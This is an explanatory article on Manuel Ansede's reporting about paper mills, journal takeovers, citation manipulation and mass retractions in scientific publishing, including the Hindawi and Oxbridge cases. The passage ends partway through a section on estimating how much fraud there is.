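# Manuel Ansede's reporting on paper mills and mass retractions in scientific publishing

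## Manuel Ansede's investigations and the business of scientific publishing

Manuel Ansede is a science journalist at the Spanish newspaper El País and a co-founder of Materia, its science section. He studied veterinary medicine at the Complutense University of Madrid and took a master's degree in science journalism, according to the Live Forever Club's online profile *Manuel Ansede*. Since 2023 he has reported repeatedly on fraud and profit in scientific publishing. Some of his articles cover paper mills, businesses that produce fabricated or very poor studies or sell places in a study's author list. Others cover researchers who inflate their own records and journals that earn more the more they publish. Journals retract such papers, often years late, by issuing a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on them. When many papers share a fault, a publisher may retract hundreds together.

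His main investigations, in order of date:

- On 31 March 2023, in *One of the world’s most cited scientists, Rafael Luque, suspended without pay* (2023), Ansede reported that the University of Córdoba had suspended a chemist for 13 years for working at other centres while on a full-time contract, a penalty Luque put down to "pure envy".
- In April 2023 he revealed that Saudi universities were paying foreign scientists up to €70,000 a year to name a Saudi institution as their main employer, a story he followed up in *Dozens of the world’s most cited scientists* (2024).
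- On 4 June 2023 he wrote about José Manuel Lorenzo, a Spanish meat researcher with his name on 176 papers in one year; iSchools' *Factory-Farming of Articles* (2023), from an association of information schools, gives a summary.
- In spring 2024, in *The seven lies of the AI expert who cited himself*, he described how Juan Manuel Corchado, then the only candidate for rector of the University of Salamanca, had multiplied the citations to his own work; Corchado denies fraud.
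- At the end of January 2025 he described the purchase of established journals by Oxbridge Publishing House, a British company, in an article that the magazine Arquitectura Viva excerpted under his byline as *Scientific Fraud* (2025).
- On 17 November 2026 he reported that three journals had retracted six papers by the economist Daniel Balsalobre, who denies knowingly taking part in fraud, according to Universo Abierto's *Seis investigaciones de Daniel Balsalobre* (2026), a summary on a University of Salamanca library blog.
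- In December 2026 he turned to Scientific Reports, the world's largest scientific journal, in *La mayor revista científica del mundo dispara las alarmas* (2026); its chief editor denies having lowered standards for profit.

### How a paper is published and why counts matter

A researcher who has a result writes a manuscript and submits it to a journal. An editor, usually a scientist in the field, decides whether to send it for peer review, in which other researchers assess it and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. The editor then makes the decision. Hardly anyone involved earns much from this process. Editors are sometimes paid, reviewers mostly work for nothing and authors sometimes pay, according to the course slides *This is water*. Some papers instead go through a special issue, a themed collection in a journal, usually run by a guest editor from outside its staff.

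Most of the citation counts that Ansede writes about come from three databases: Web of Science, run by the data company Clarivate; Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier; and Google Scholar. A citation should mean that one study used another, but the databases can record only that the reference exists. This allows citation manipulation, which means adding irrelevant references to make a researcher or journal look more influential. Integrity sleuths, who look for fraud and error in published papers, do much of the checking after publication, often unpaid and sometimes under a pseudonym. One of their clues is the tortured phrase, an odd substitute for a standard scientific term, left by software that rewrites copied text.

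Researchers have a reason to buy a place in an author list because published papers help them get jobs and funding. Walter and Mullins, two biologists at the University of California, explain how this came about in *From symbiont to parasite* (2019). Journals began in the 17th century as a way to spread results. They argue that the internet has made that function far less important, and that journals now matter almost entirely as a place for researchers to compete professionally. Researchers claim credit for a discovery by publishing it, then show their papers to universities and funders to get a job or money for a laboratory. The committees that make these decisions can count papers more quickly than they can read them. In his June 2023 article, Ansede wrote that evaluators measure researchers' performance "practically by weight", and that pay rises, promotions, project funding and prestige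 all depend on the result. Arrilucea reported in *'Publica o muere'* (December 2026) that the criteria for promotion in Spanish research still value the number of papers above all.

The Saudi payments worked because the Shanghai Ranking, the most influential university league table, raises an institution's score for each employee on Clarivate's list of about 7,000 highly cited researchers. The number of listed scientists who claimed a Saudi post fell from 109 in 2022 to 26 in November 2024. Ansede links the fall to his newspaper's exposure of the scheme, though Clarivate was also tightening its filters and excluded a record 2,000 people that year.

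### From subscriptions to publication fees

For most of the 20th century, readers paid for journals, chiefly through university libraries. Stephen Buranyi, in *Is the staggeringly profitable business of scientific publishing bad for science?* (reposted 2024), describes how odd this arrangement looks from outside, because scientists write the articles and check one another's work for free, and publishers then sell the product back to libraries funded largely by public money. *The Drain of Scientific Publishing* (2025) reports that Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis together earned more than $7.1 billion in journal revenue in 2024, and that their profit margins stayed above 30% throughout the preceding five years.

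The alternative is the publication fee, which authors or their institutions pay a journal to make a paper free to read. *How Scientific Publishers’ Extreme Fees Put Profit Over Progress*, in The Nation, reports that NeuroImage, a leading brain imaging journal, charged $3,450 a paper. A productive laboratory publishes eight to 12 papers a year, which would cost $27,600 to $41,400 at that rate. Journals still charge for subscriptions too, so researchers often pay twice, once to publish and again to read. In *Entrevista con el profesor Emilio Delgado López-Cózar*, Villasante (2024) discusses this complaint with the University of Granada professor, whom Ansede often quotes.

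Publication fees give journals a financial reason to accept more papers. A subscription journal loses nothing directly when it rejects a paper, and may even gain, since libraries pay for selectiveness. A journal funded by fees has to handle every submission but earns money only from those it accepts. An imaginary journal with 10,000 submissions a year and a fee of €2,490, which is what Scientific Reports charges, would take about €6.2 million if it accepted a quarter of them and about €12.5 million if it accepted half, for much the same work. Researchers gain as well, because each acceptance adds a publication to their CVs, so neither they nor the journal has an immediate reason to object to lower standards.

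As evidence that publishing has moved in this direction, Ansede cites a count of mega-journals by John Ioannidis, a Stanford specialist in biomedical statistics. Ioannidis defined these as journals that publish more than 2,000 papers a year. In 2015, about a dozen biomedical journals passed that threshold, and they published 6% of the field's output. By 2023, there were 55, and they published almost a quarter. The average share per journal barely changed, at around half a per cent, so the combined share grew because there were more mega-journals.

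Half of the largest journals belonged to a single company, MDPI, based in Basel. Its biggest journal at the time published nearly 17,000 studies a year and charged more than $2,500 for each. Authors could be published within a month, compared with a typical six months elsewhere. Ansede reports that about 85% of MDPI's papers appear in special issues, whose guest editors may publish one or more of their own articles for free. Delgado López-Cózar and his Granada colleague Alberto Martín-Martín found that MDPI journals carried 0.9% of Spain's scientific output in 2015, close to the world figure of 0.6%. Six years later the Spanish share was nearly 15%, double that in the rest of the world. These figures fit the idea that scientists publish where their evaluation system encourages them to.

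They do not show that the papers were bad. Fees let anyone read a paper, including people whose library could never afford the subscription. Important scientific and funding organisations support the model, according to *The artificial intelligence revolution*, a critical account which objects that fees push publishers further towards quantity and make it harder for researchers in poorer countries to take part. A journal can also be large by design. PLOS ONE, the first of the mega-journals, asked its reviewers whether a study was sound and left readers to judge its importance. That policy is defensible, and it was bound to admit more papers. Mark Hahnel, who works on the research repository Figshare, argues more broadly in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (2026) that an infrastructure that cannot cope is a different problem from too much publishing, and that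 what matters is who does the checking.

The case for publishing many papers looks weaker when it comes to peer review. Reviewers are mostly volunteers, and a journal that doubles its output needs about twice as many of them, or twice the hours from those it has. A publisher can meet that demand honestly, but readers can't easily tell whether it has.

The risk of losing its place in the databases is ultimately what restrains a fee-charging journal. Evaluators tend to count only papers in journals listed by Web of Science or Scopus, so researchers stop submitting to a journal that is dropped. Clarivate removed Science of the Total Environment, a very large Elsevier journal, from Web of Science after more than a year "on hold", as a reader pointed out under *Weekend reads* (2025), a digest from Retraction Watch, an American organisation that tracks retractions. El País published a long article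 on the journal's fall on 28 November 2025. A few days later, in *Yet Another Elsevier Scandal* (2025), the blogger telescoper noted that the journal still seemed to be in Scopus, Elsevier's own database, and put half the blame on the institutions that go along with such publishers.

### The Oxbridge purchases

A journal takes years to earn a listing, which passes to a new owner along with the journal's name. Ansede's article on Oxbridge Publishing House is about people who appear to have seen the value in that. It draws on research by Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar, who had posted *Invasion of the journal snatchers* (2025) two days earlier. They used public documents: company registrations, archived copies of journal websites, invoices that authors had left in university repositories, and emails that editors had made public.

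The emails show that a purchase begins when an intermediary writes to the editor of an established journal with an offer, which in several Spanish cases was between $250,000 and $350,000. One editor who had no intention of selling kept a Singapore-based intermediary talking and learned that the company hoped to acquire around 100 journals and resell them to a large commercial publisher. After a sale, many journals introduce a publication fee or steeply raise their existing one. They often also publish far more papers, with most of the increase coming from authors outside the journal's old community. Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar counted at least 36 journals bought since 2020, seven of them Spanish. They also found widespread use of fake DOIs (the permanent identifiers used to locate papers) and of DOIs that belonged to other documents.

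After its sale, Tobacco Regulatory Science, an American journal among the 36, handled as many articles in two months as it previously had in two to three years. Many of the manuscripts had nothing to do with tobacco. The entire editorial team of Kurdish Studies resigned and warned that later articles had not been peer reviewed, even if the journal claimed otherwise.

Comunicar, a Spanish journal of communication and education, had ranked in the top tenth of its field since 2018. Oxbridge acquired it in 2023. Three academics who had agreed to edit an issue wrote in an open letter that they had been unable to reach the new editorial team all year. Clarivate removed the journal from Web of Science in November 2024. In January 2025 the journal's website went down, and when it came back the article files would not open. Clarivate also removed Cuadernos de Economía, after finding anomalous citation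 patterns, and had removed Revista de Psicología del Deporte by January 2025. The journals were removed only after authors had paid, and the Spanish academics who built them did not get them back. Jaume I University in Castellón has since banned the sale of journals published under its name.

According to the extract of Ansede's article in Library Learning Space's *Study by two Spanish researchers exposes Oxbridge Publishing House’s ‘invasion’* (2025), the company has its headquarters in an 1879 mansion in Solihull, near Birmingham, and the British company register lists Muhammad Haseeb, a Pakistani citizen, as its owner. The extract contains no reply from Haseeb or the company. It attributes all 36 purchases to Haseeb's business, but Oxbridge dates only from 2022, and the Granada study more cautiously attributes the purchases to a wider network of recently founded companies and intermediaries.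 Ownership within that network is still unclear. Even so, this is a much stronger case than a count of mega-journals, because the growth came with off-topic papers, false identifiers and editors who could not reach their own journal.

### How Ansede gathers his evidence

Scholars did most of the investigating in the Oxbridge story, but Ansede has also commissioned counts himself. In April 2023, when colleagues of the chemist Damià Barceló were calling for his suspension over his Saudi affiliations, Ansede asked Ioannidis to analyse Barceló's output for the newspaper. According to the article, which the campaigner Miguel Ángel Gallardo later copied into a request for information to the Catalan authorities, Ioannidis found that Barceló had published 67 studies in 2015 alone, and 196 articles over the years in Science of the Total Environment, where he was co-editor-in-chief. Barceló told the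 newspaper that he had received project funding from Riyadh, not a personal payment, and that the Saudi affiliation was a condition of collecting samples there. Ansede also included a caution from Ioannidis, somewhat at odds with the rest of the article, that some of the best scientists are also the most productive and that care is needed not to penalise them for it.

Counts like these are the firmest part of Ansede's work because anyone with access to Scopus can repeat them. Readers have to trust his account of internal documents, such as the emails he obtained for the Corchado story, in which he reports that members of a research group were told to add a ready-made list of references to their papers. He also spoke to more than 40 people for that story, and he describes how he sought a reply. On 23 April 2024 the newspaper sent Corchado copies of two of the presentations at issue and asked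 twice for an interview, and Corchado read the messages but didn't answer. The headline, which refers to "seven lies", is harsher than some of the article's evidence, which in places is one person's account against another's.

For the June 2023 article on Lorenzo, El País requested prices from an Indian company that sends offers to Spanish scientists. The company offered to list a buyer as first author of a finished study for about $500, and promised publication with a publisher such as Elsevier, Springer Nature or Wiley. iSchools remarked that it was less clear whether the company could have kept that promise.

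## How paper mills sell authorship and place papers in journals

The $500 offer is separate from Lorenzo's own case. For the same article, El País asked Ioannidis to count the output of Spain's most productive researchers. Lorenzo came first with 176 papers in 2022, about one every two days, while most people in his field publish a dozen a year at most. The ecologist Josep Peñuelas came second with 112. These figures are in the article's opening, which the Latin American science forum CILAC reposted as *A scientist who publishes a study every two days shows the darker* (2023).

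The University of Vigo, where Lorenzo is an associate professor, had proclaimed him the world's greatest meat expert. A French researcher prominent at the field's international congresses told Ansede he had never heard of Lorenzo. The title came from an American ranking designed for medicine, which counted 117 papers Lorenzo had published since 2010, according to the local news site vigoe.es. He put his name to more than 117 papers in 2022 alone.

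Ansede was more interested in the subjects of some papers. Lorenzo had begun publishing with little-known foreign researchers on topics unrelated to meat. One study, with co-authors from India and Saudi Arabia, dealt with bee venom as a treatment for gum disease and appeared in the MDPI journal Antioxidants. Lorenzo told the newspaper by telephone that he did not know these co-authors in person and was not an expert on the topics. He "categorically denies" having used a paper mill, according to extracts that C C (2023) posted on a discussion forum, though he said he knew of a market in authorship.

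His answers give reason to question what he contributed to the bee venom study. They are not evidence that he paid to be listed as an author, since researchers also join papers as a favour or in return for help with the text. He has continued to publish in his own field. The Universidade de Vigo's *Publicacions de JOSE MANUEL LORENZO RODRIGUEZ* lists 1,050 publications, including 2024 studies of dry-cured ham, turkey meat and cooked pork.

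The Indian company offered first authorship for $500. In most sciences, that position goes to whoever did the largest share of the work.

### Producing the paper and selling the author list

*A Sting Inside a Papermill* is one of the few direct accounts of how mills produce their manuscripts. In it, Szabo, a professor of pharmacology at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, reproduces messages he exchanged in 2025 with a business using the name Anzen Academy of Science. He had received an unsolicited email offering to pay him to help clients write and submit papers. He pretended to be interested, and the conversation moved to WhatsApp.

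The recruiter, "Julia", offered him two kinds of work. He could write a paper to a client's requirements and see it through to acceptance. She quoted $5,000 for a research article, provided the client took every author place and the journal had an impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations to its recent papers) of four to five. Or he could take a finished manuscript, polish it and get it into a journal where he was an editor. A colleague, "Ariana", then sent him a manuscript on gastric cancer and offered $1,000 to do this, with 80% due on acceptance and the rest once the paper was online.

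When Szabo asked for proof that the company paid, Ariana sent screenshots of payment requests. They showed more than $5,000 in payments over a few weeks, including $1,500 payments for whole articles and $50 payments that Szabo took to be for individual figures. If he is right, the company divides the work among freelancers. But the screenshots came from people trying to win his trust, and he blocked both numbers before any money changed hands. The gastric cancer manuscript was identical to a preprint, a version posted online before peer review, that listed eight authors in China. Szabo considers it typical of paper-mill output. It is unclear from the messages who wrote it, or whether the eight listed authors knew that Ariana was offering it to editors.

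The sale of author places is better documented. In January 2024 Retraction Watch published a six-month investigation into iTrilon, a company in Chennai, India, as a companion to a longer article in Science. The company's scientific director advertised "readymade" publications to scientists on WhatsApp and claimed to have connections at journals that let him guarantee acceptance in many cases.

In July 2023 Siddhesh Zadey, a young researcher visiting his parents in India, received one of these adverts. It offered places on a study that the journal Life Neuroscience had supposedly accepted, for between $290 and $400 each. Zadey posed as a naive medical student and asked for the fifth place, but the company told him it was "on hold for another client". About two weeks later the journal published the paper, which described experiments in rats with a citrus compound that might protect against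 Alzheimer's disease. The fifth author was Dionisio Lorenzo Lorenzo Villegas, dean of health sciences at the Universidad Fernando Pessoa-Canarias in Las Palmas. He is not the same person as the meat researcher.

Retraction Watch then compared the dean's other publications with iTrilon's adverts. At least six of the seven articles he had published in 2023 matched an advert. Their subjects included fungal meningitis in Mexico, tattoo inks, Parkinson's disease and colorectal cancer screening. His co-authors, who had all been Spanish until then, now came from several continents.

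Lorenzo Villegas said he had answered a company on LinkedIn looking for translators and reviewers. Asked whether it was iTrilon, he replied, "Yes, I guess so." He said he had revised and edited the Alzheimer's paper, and he acknowledged making a payment, which he believed covered the journal's publication fee. But according to its website, the journal charged no fee for articles submitted in 2023 or 2024. He did not reply to later questions about the other papers.

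Two of his co-authors denied any knowledge of the adverts. MDPI, which had published two of the papers, said the titles and numbers of authors did not immediately match the adverts, and it would open an investigation if it received clearer evidence. That objection is reasonable when the match is based on subject alone. It is weaker for the Alzheimer's paper, which appeared in another publisher's journal, because Zadey had asked about a numbered author position before that paper was published.

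### Getting the paper accepted

A buyer gains nothing until a journal accepts the paper, so a mill needs some control over peer review. The simplest way to get it is to pay an editor, as Anzen proposed. Julia asked Szabo whether he could get articles accepted at all four journals he had named, and when he mentioned special issues, she invited him to tell her about any he was editing.

Researchers can also offer authorship in exchange for help. In May 2023 one of Lorenzo Villegas's co-authors, a researcher in Chennai, wrote to Zadey offering co-authorship if Zadey would review his work and support it as an editor. He also offered co-authorship in return for help with publication fees. Zadey was not on any editorial board. The researcher did not answer Retraction Watch's emails.

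Tanu.pro, one of the largest paper mills in Europe, creates new email addresses to submit papers, according to Abalkina and Kleiner in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*. Whoever controls such an address can answer the reviewers without the named author taking part. Mills also set up addresses resembling those of real scientists and review papers in their names, according to Szabo.

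Reviewers can also exploit their position without a paper mill. In his November 2026 article on the economist Daniel Balsalobre, Ansede reported that Balsalobre had accepted more than 650 invitations to review papers and had sometimes recommended his own work. One paper, on ChatGPT in higher education, received a recommendation to cite seven of his publications, all in environmental economics. According to Universo Abierto, Balsalobre says he may have been careless and too trusting but denies knowingly taking part in fraud. His university has asked its research ethics committee for a report.

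Special issues give paper mills the most opportunity, because a guest editor can influence whether a whole batch of papers is published. Guest editors are usually unpaid. Journals often approach them, but researchers can also propose a theme. There are many more special issues than there used to be. MDPI published nearly 400 in 2013 and opened almost 56,000 a decade later. The company says papers in special issues go through exactly the same peer review as any others.

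### The Manogaran allegations

On 12 April 2022, about 40 journal editors received an email accusing the data scientist Gunasekaran Manogaran and others of running a business that sold research papers. The sender claimed to have worked with Manogaran. Undark's *In a Tipster’s Note, a View of Science Publishing’s Achilles Heel* made the email public in June 2023. In October, Ansede published an article calling the alleged operation a "megafactory". CILAC's *A megafactory of false scientific studies affects a Spanish vice-rector and three* (2023) reproduces the article's opening.

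According to the email, the organisers used a website to take bulk orders from researchers in places such as China and Taiwan, where doctoral students and doctors are under pressure to publish. They then proposed special issues to dozens or even hundreds of journals. Journals that agreed sometimes appointed members of the group as guest editors, who could then write the peer reviews themselves, answer them and add citations to their own work. Ansede, however, identifies the main buyers as Indian and Chinese researchers.

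Manogaran told Undark that the allegations were "false information" and that people might have misunderstood his collaborations with many professors. He declined to discuss the allegations in detail, saying he was about to go on an extended holiday. Undark could not confirm the sender's identity. Manogaran earned his doctorate at the Vellore Institute of Technology in India, where the sender suggested the business might have begun. The institute said it did not tolerate such practices and had asked for an investigation.

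Vicente García Díaz, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Oviedo whom the email named as a collaborator, told Undark that Manogaran had run about 20 special issues under García Díaz's name. Manogaran had also put García Díaz's name on his own colleagues' papers, and García Díaz had not objected. "I'm not a dishonest person," he wrote, adding that he had been stupid to trust the wrong man.

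Undark also obtained text messages between the two, in which Manogaran boasted of having guest-edited 25 special issues and of gaining 3,000 citations in two years. He said he worked with professors abroad to "help them to improve their profile". In such an arrangement, the professor gets publications and citations for little work, and the organiser gets a respectable name to put on the next proposal. Citations to García Díaz and to each of seven other alleged collaborators rose quickly over five years.

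Two other professors on the list described looser ties. Seifedine Kadry, who works in Norway, said he had ended his partnership with Manogaran after noticing Manogaran's retractions and his proposals for special issues on subjects neither of them knew, such as sport. Kadry said he had made no money and had seen nothing that suggested a paper mill. But the editor of Information Processing & Management cancelled an issue Kadry was guest-editing, after warning him three times, because of concerns about how many papers he recommended for acceptance and whether the peer review was genuine. Ching-Hsien Hsu, in Taiwan, said he had agreed to joint special issues if Manogaran told him before using his name, but that Manogaran often had not.

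The publisher Elsevier investigated two special issues of its journal Aggression and Violent Behavior and retracted all 69 articles it judged to be affected. It found severely compromised peer review, nonsensical figures and authors with little or no scientific record. A spokesperson told Undark that the journal had perhaps placed "too much faith" in its guest editors. García Díaz, one of the three guest editors, said that Manogaran had run one of the issues under his name.

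Ansede's article concerned Rubén González Crespo, vice-rector of another Spanish institution, the private Universidad Internacional de La Rioja (UNIR), and three of his colleagues. González Crespo, a computer engineer, was one of the most cited researchers in the world. According to the summary in CILAC's list of Ansede's articles, the four had 16 retracted papers between them and said they were the victims of an Indian professor. Their defence is plausible, since Hsu made a similar complaint about the use of his name, but a willing participant might say the same thing, and the retractions alone don't show which is true.

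The two investigations start from the same email, so they are not fully independent. Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigates such networks, gave Undark the correspondence and also appears in Ansede's article. He told Undark that he could not know which researchers were complicit and which had taken part unwittingly.

### What the buyer gets

David Bimler, a retired psychologist who tracks suspect publications, described some of the journals to Undark as "write-only", but a paper that nobody reads can still help its buyer get a job or a promotion, and sometimes influence over other people's papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also looks for fraud, said that some alleged mill workers had later joined the editorial boards of journals. He gave the example of an engineer on the board of Scientific Reports, who did not respond to Undark. The journal's chief editor later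 said that it had already parted ways with the engineer over irregularities in his handling of papers, and that his name had stayed on the website by mistake.

Mills also sell papers for publication at conferences, which may check them less carefully than journals do. Sánchez Caballero's *Fraude en los congresos* (2026) reports that a scientific society retracted 1,400 papers linked to mills at once in November 2026. Abalkina and Kleiner cite an estimate of 400,000 paper-mill studies overall, but Social Science Space's *An Investigation Showing How Fake Academic Papers Contaminate Scientific Literature* (2025) warns that the size of the problem is exceedingly hard to establish.

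### How far the evidence goes

A price quotation, such as the one El País obtained, proves that a company was willing to offer authorship for money, but not that it had a paper to sell or could get one published. It also doesn't identify a buyer. Szabo's messages are slightly stronger evidence because they came with a manuscript, but they don't show that a sale took place.

The whistleblower's email described a whole scheme and named people, so journalists and publishers could check its claims. Much of what they found supports the claims about special issues. García Díaz's account, the text messages and Elsevier's findings all point to guest editors who were not doing the job themselves. The alleged sale of author places has much less support. One journal editor told Undark that articles had been bought and sold in a special issue run by someone on the list, but he would not elaborate. García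 Díaz admitted to lending his name, which is serious for an editor but is not an admission that he sold anything.

An advert that matches a later paper is better evidence of a sale, especially if someone saved the advert before the paper appeared, but it can't show which authors paid or whether the others knew. For the Alzheimer's paper, the dean also said that he made a payment, to a company he thought was probably iTrilon, for a paper in a journal that charged no fee. This case is the closest any of these investigations comes to documenting a purchase from advert to publication, though the dean maintains that he did real work on the text.

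## How fraudulent papers are detected and retracted

Sleuths can match only a few papers to an advert, so they usually start with the published paper. They look for traces a mill left when it wrote or submitted the text, and many post their findings on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research.

### Adverts, images and odd wording

Nick Wise, the Cambridge researcher who gave Undark the Manogaran correspondence, tracks both adverts and papers. In 2023 he found Facebook posts in which Olive Academic, a Chinese paper mill, offered journal editors money to accept papers. Further investigation uncovered payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed up, according to George Washington University's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar*.

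Wise also compares the details that authors give when they submit papers. In September 2022 he posted about a special issue on wireless energy harvesting, from the publisher Hindawi, that had 40 papers so far. Ten of them had arrived on the same day, with near-identical email addresses from a university that none of the authors attended. A reader quoted his post in a comment on Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). One borrowed address might have an innocent explanation, but ten in a day suggest that a single person or group submitted all the papers.

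Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist in California, searches papers for repeated images, including ones that someone has rotated, mirrored or cropped. Biologists often publish photographs of cells or protein bands as evidence of their results, so the same photograph should not represent two different experiments. Bik and two colleagues checked more than 20,000 papers from 1995 to 2014 and found inappropriate duplication in 3.8% of them. At least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation. In others, a researcher may have pasted in the wrong file by mistake.

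That excuse is less plausible when unrelated teams publish the same picture. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues used PubPeer reports to map 2,213 papers connected by shared images. Papers in the same cluster tended to come out around the same time and with the same few publishers, as one would expect if a mill drew on a single bank of images and placed its papers in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers.

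The Problematic Paper Screener, a website run by the French computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, automates the search for tortured phrases. These can appear when someone copies a passage and puts it through paraphrasing software to get past a plagiarism check. The software replaces each word with a rough synonym, so "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". The plagiarism checker no longer finds a match, but no computer scientist would normally use the new phrase. Once a sleuth has noticed it, the Screener can search millions of other papers for it and list the matches. In 2021 Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov reported finding "counterfeit consciousness" and similar phrases in Microprocessors and Microsystems, an Elsevier journal.

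A person still needs to read each paper on the Screener's list. Its authors may have used the software on their own clumsy English, or they may be quoting the phrase to criticise it, as Cabanac and his colleagues did. A paper with copied wording may also contain real data. The flag is more serious if the paper also has irrelevant references, a borrowed email address or results that don't match its methods.

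### The Hindawi retractions

The Hindawi case is useful context for Ansede's main investigations, none of which concerns Hindawi, because it is so large and because the publisher could see records that sleuths cannot. Hindawi was an Egyptian company with about 250 journals, which it funded through publication fees. On 5 January 2021 the American publisher Wiley announced that it was buying the company for $298 million, in a press release titled *Wiley Announces the Acquisition of Hindawi*.

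Wiley's purchase of Hindawi seemed to go well at first. Wiley's chief executive, Brian Napack, reported 36% growth in Hindawi's article output and "exceptional margins", as Zhang (2023) recalls in *Is Hindawi “well-positioned for revitalization?”*, a critical guest post on the blog of the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop. Over the same period, sleuths were posting thousands of PubPeer comments about papers in hundreds of Hindawi special issues. One paper, on the political education of the Chinese Communist Party, was submitted and peer reviewed in a single day and appeared in a special issue on AI in healthcare.

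Hindawi began its own investigation in April 2022, after a chief editor raised concerns about one special issue. In the reviewer records, the integrity team found reviews with duplicated text, reviewers who replied extremely quickly, and a few people who did a great many reviews. It then found the same people active in other journals. In September 2022 Hindawi said it would retract 511 papers across 16 journals based on reviewer activity alone. A company vice-president told Retraction Watch that he suspected "coordinated peer review rings" of editors and reviewers, and that some of the manuscripts appeared to come from paper mills.

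Zhang complains that Wiley's announcement gave the sleuths no credit. But the following month Hindawi thanked Bishop and Wise for helping it expand the investigation, in a statement to Times Higher Education for its article *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster*.

Hindawi's special issues failed much as the two at Elsevier did, because the publisher trusted guest editors to run the peer review. Hindawi did not always know who those editors were. One, whose profile described him as a doctoral student in Hong Kong, approved many nonsensical manuscripts for two journals. The student told his university that he had never answered Hindawi's emails about the issues, and the university, in its report, blamed someone who had used his identity.

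Wiley paused its special issues, warned other publishers about the people involved and added checks, including AI-based screening. On 4 April 2023 it announced that it would retract an estimated 1,200 more papers, after 200 of its editorial staff had gone through the suspect papers by hand. UKSG (2023), a British association of librarians and publishers, published excerpts from the statement. Two weeks before the announcement, Clarivate had removed 19 Hindawi journals from Web of Science.

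The number of retractions soon passed Wiley's estimate. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley put the lost revenue at $35–40 million for that financial year, more than a tenth of what it had paid for Hindawi, and decided to drop the name.

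By May 2024 Wiley had retracted more than 11,300 papers in two years and was closing 19 journals, according to an excerpt in UKSG (2024). A Wiley spokesperson accepted that fraud had affected some of the journals but attributed the closures to other factors, such as low submission rates. Chemistry World's *Nineteen journals shut down by Wiley following delisting and paper mill problems* reports that the company called the closures normal business practice.

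Hindawi retracted thousands of papers using the same general notice, which listed six possible signs of manipulation, such as irrelevant content or compromised peer review, and stated that "one or more" applied. The publisher added that it had not investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation. The 11,300 retractions therefore do not establish that every paper was bought.

Hindawi's retractions do seem to have been justified. In *Hindawi's mass retraction of "Special Issues" papers* (2023), a post on her blog Science Integrity Digest, Bik examined some of the papers and found serious faults in each. One article described acne on the lower legs of patients aged 40 to 79, and cited a reference on measuring skull tumours to support a statement about acne treatment. Another reported on newborns admitted to "XXX Hospital". Any reviewer who read these papers should have noticed the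 faults.

Wiley and its critics disagree about who was responsible. Napack blamed "external misconduct by non-Wiley editors and reviewers". Zhang asks how those people got such power over the journals, and why they kept it long after sleuths had flagged them. The blogger jamesclaims, in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, adds that special-issue scams were already well known and had affected other publishers. The critics are more convincing, because the evidence that led to the first 511 retractions was in Hindawi's own reviewer records, which nobody outside the company could have checked.

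Zhang also found that papers kept appearing in special issues during the supposed pause, and that four journals published questionable articles after Hindawi announced their closure. Some of these may have come from a backlog, since one had been accepted 604 days earlier. Zhang was more worried that Wiley had promised screening software but no additional editors.

### Citation manipulation: Corchado and Balsalobre

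In two retraction stories that Ansede has covered, the main allegation is citation manipulation, which is different from buying papers. A researcher who writes all his own papers can manipulate citations without paying anyone, by filling the papers with irrelevant references to himself or pressing other people to cite him. Someone who buys a place in an author list may never try to influence a citation count. Some mills also sell citations, so the two practices can overlap, but evidence of one does not establish the other.

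Juan Manuel Corchado, the Salamanca computer scientist, had 45,000 citations on Google Scholar, more than leading American specialists in his field. Google Scholar collects documents from university websites and repositories as well as journals, so even a conference abstract can add to a researcher's count. Ansede found a two-page abstract for a conference in Chennai in which Corchado cited himself 200 times. A talk for a Malaysian university included more than 150 references to his own work and another 136 to papers in a journal he edited. The same 150 or so references also appeared in differently titled presentations in Spain and Portugal.

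Ansede also identified at least three apparently invented researchers on ResearchGate, a site where scientists share papers, who seemed to exist only to cite Corchado. All three profiles disappeared on 13 March 2024, the day Corchado had arranged to speak to the newspaper. Corchado agrees that the profiles were false but says a former colleague created them to harm him, and that he and his collaborators used their cybersecurity knowledge to remove them. A ResearchGate spokesperson said there was no sign of hacking and that only an account's holder can delete it. This counts against Corchado's account of how the profiles were removed, but it doesn't show who created them.

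Corchado denies fraud. He described the documents full of self-citations as class exercises on a university website, a claim the conference papers contradict. He also said he deleted them when he realised they were inflating his record, but Ansede reports that the mass deletion began only when the newspaper started asking questions, two years after the journalist Dalmeet Singh Chawla had described the practice for Retraction Watch. Corchado became rector in 2024. Springer Nature later retracted 75 papers connected with him and his collaborators.

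Three journals retracted six papers by the economist Daniel Balsalobre. Their reasons included citation manipulation, possible undeclared conflicts of interest and irregular peer review. He published about two papers in 2015 and one every five working days in 2023, according to Universo Abierto, and collected more than 25,000 citations. The website Research.com ranked him first among Spain's rising scientists.

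Four of the six papers had appeared in Environmental Science and Pollution Research, a Springer Nature journal. Its chief editor had warned of groups of researchers who systematically cited one another and mass-produced papers. By December 2024 the journal had retracted about 250 papers, more than 90% of them on the green economy. Springer Nature is still investigating other papers by Balsalobre.

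Ansede also reported that journals had retracted 170 papers that cited Balsalobre, and that four of his collaborators had between three and eight retractions each. The 170 figure is hard to interpret, because a researcher with 25,000 citations will have some from bad papers and does not choose who cites him. It would be more informative alongside the same count for other economists in his field. Balsalobre says he broke with collaborators when he learned how they behaved, and he attributes much of the criticism to envy. The clearest evidence against him is still the review of the ChatGPT paper, because he asked for those citations himself.

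### How much fraud there is

Richardson and colleagues investigated whether fraud depends on organised groups. They started with PLOS ONE, which names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 papers and retracted 702. For each of 18,329 editors, the researchers calculated how many retracted papers to expect by chance, given the retraction rate in the years when that editor was active. They did the same for papers with critical PubPeer comments, and looked for authors whose papers went unusually often to the editors they had flagged.

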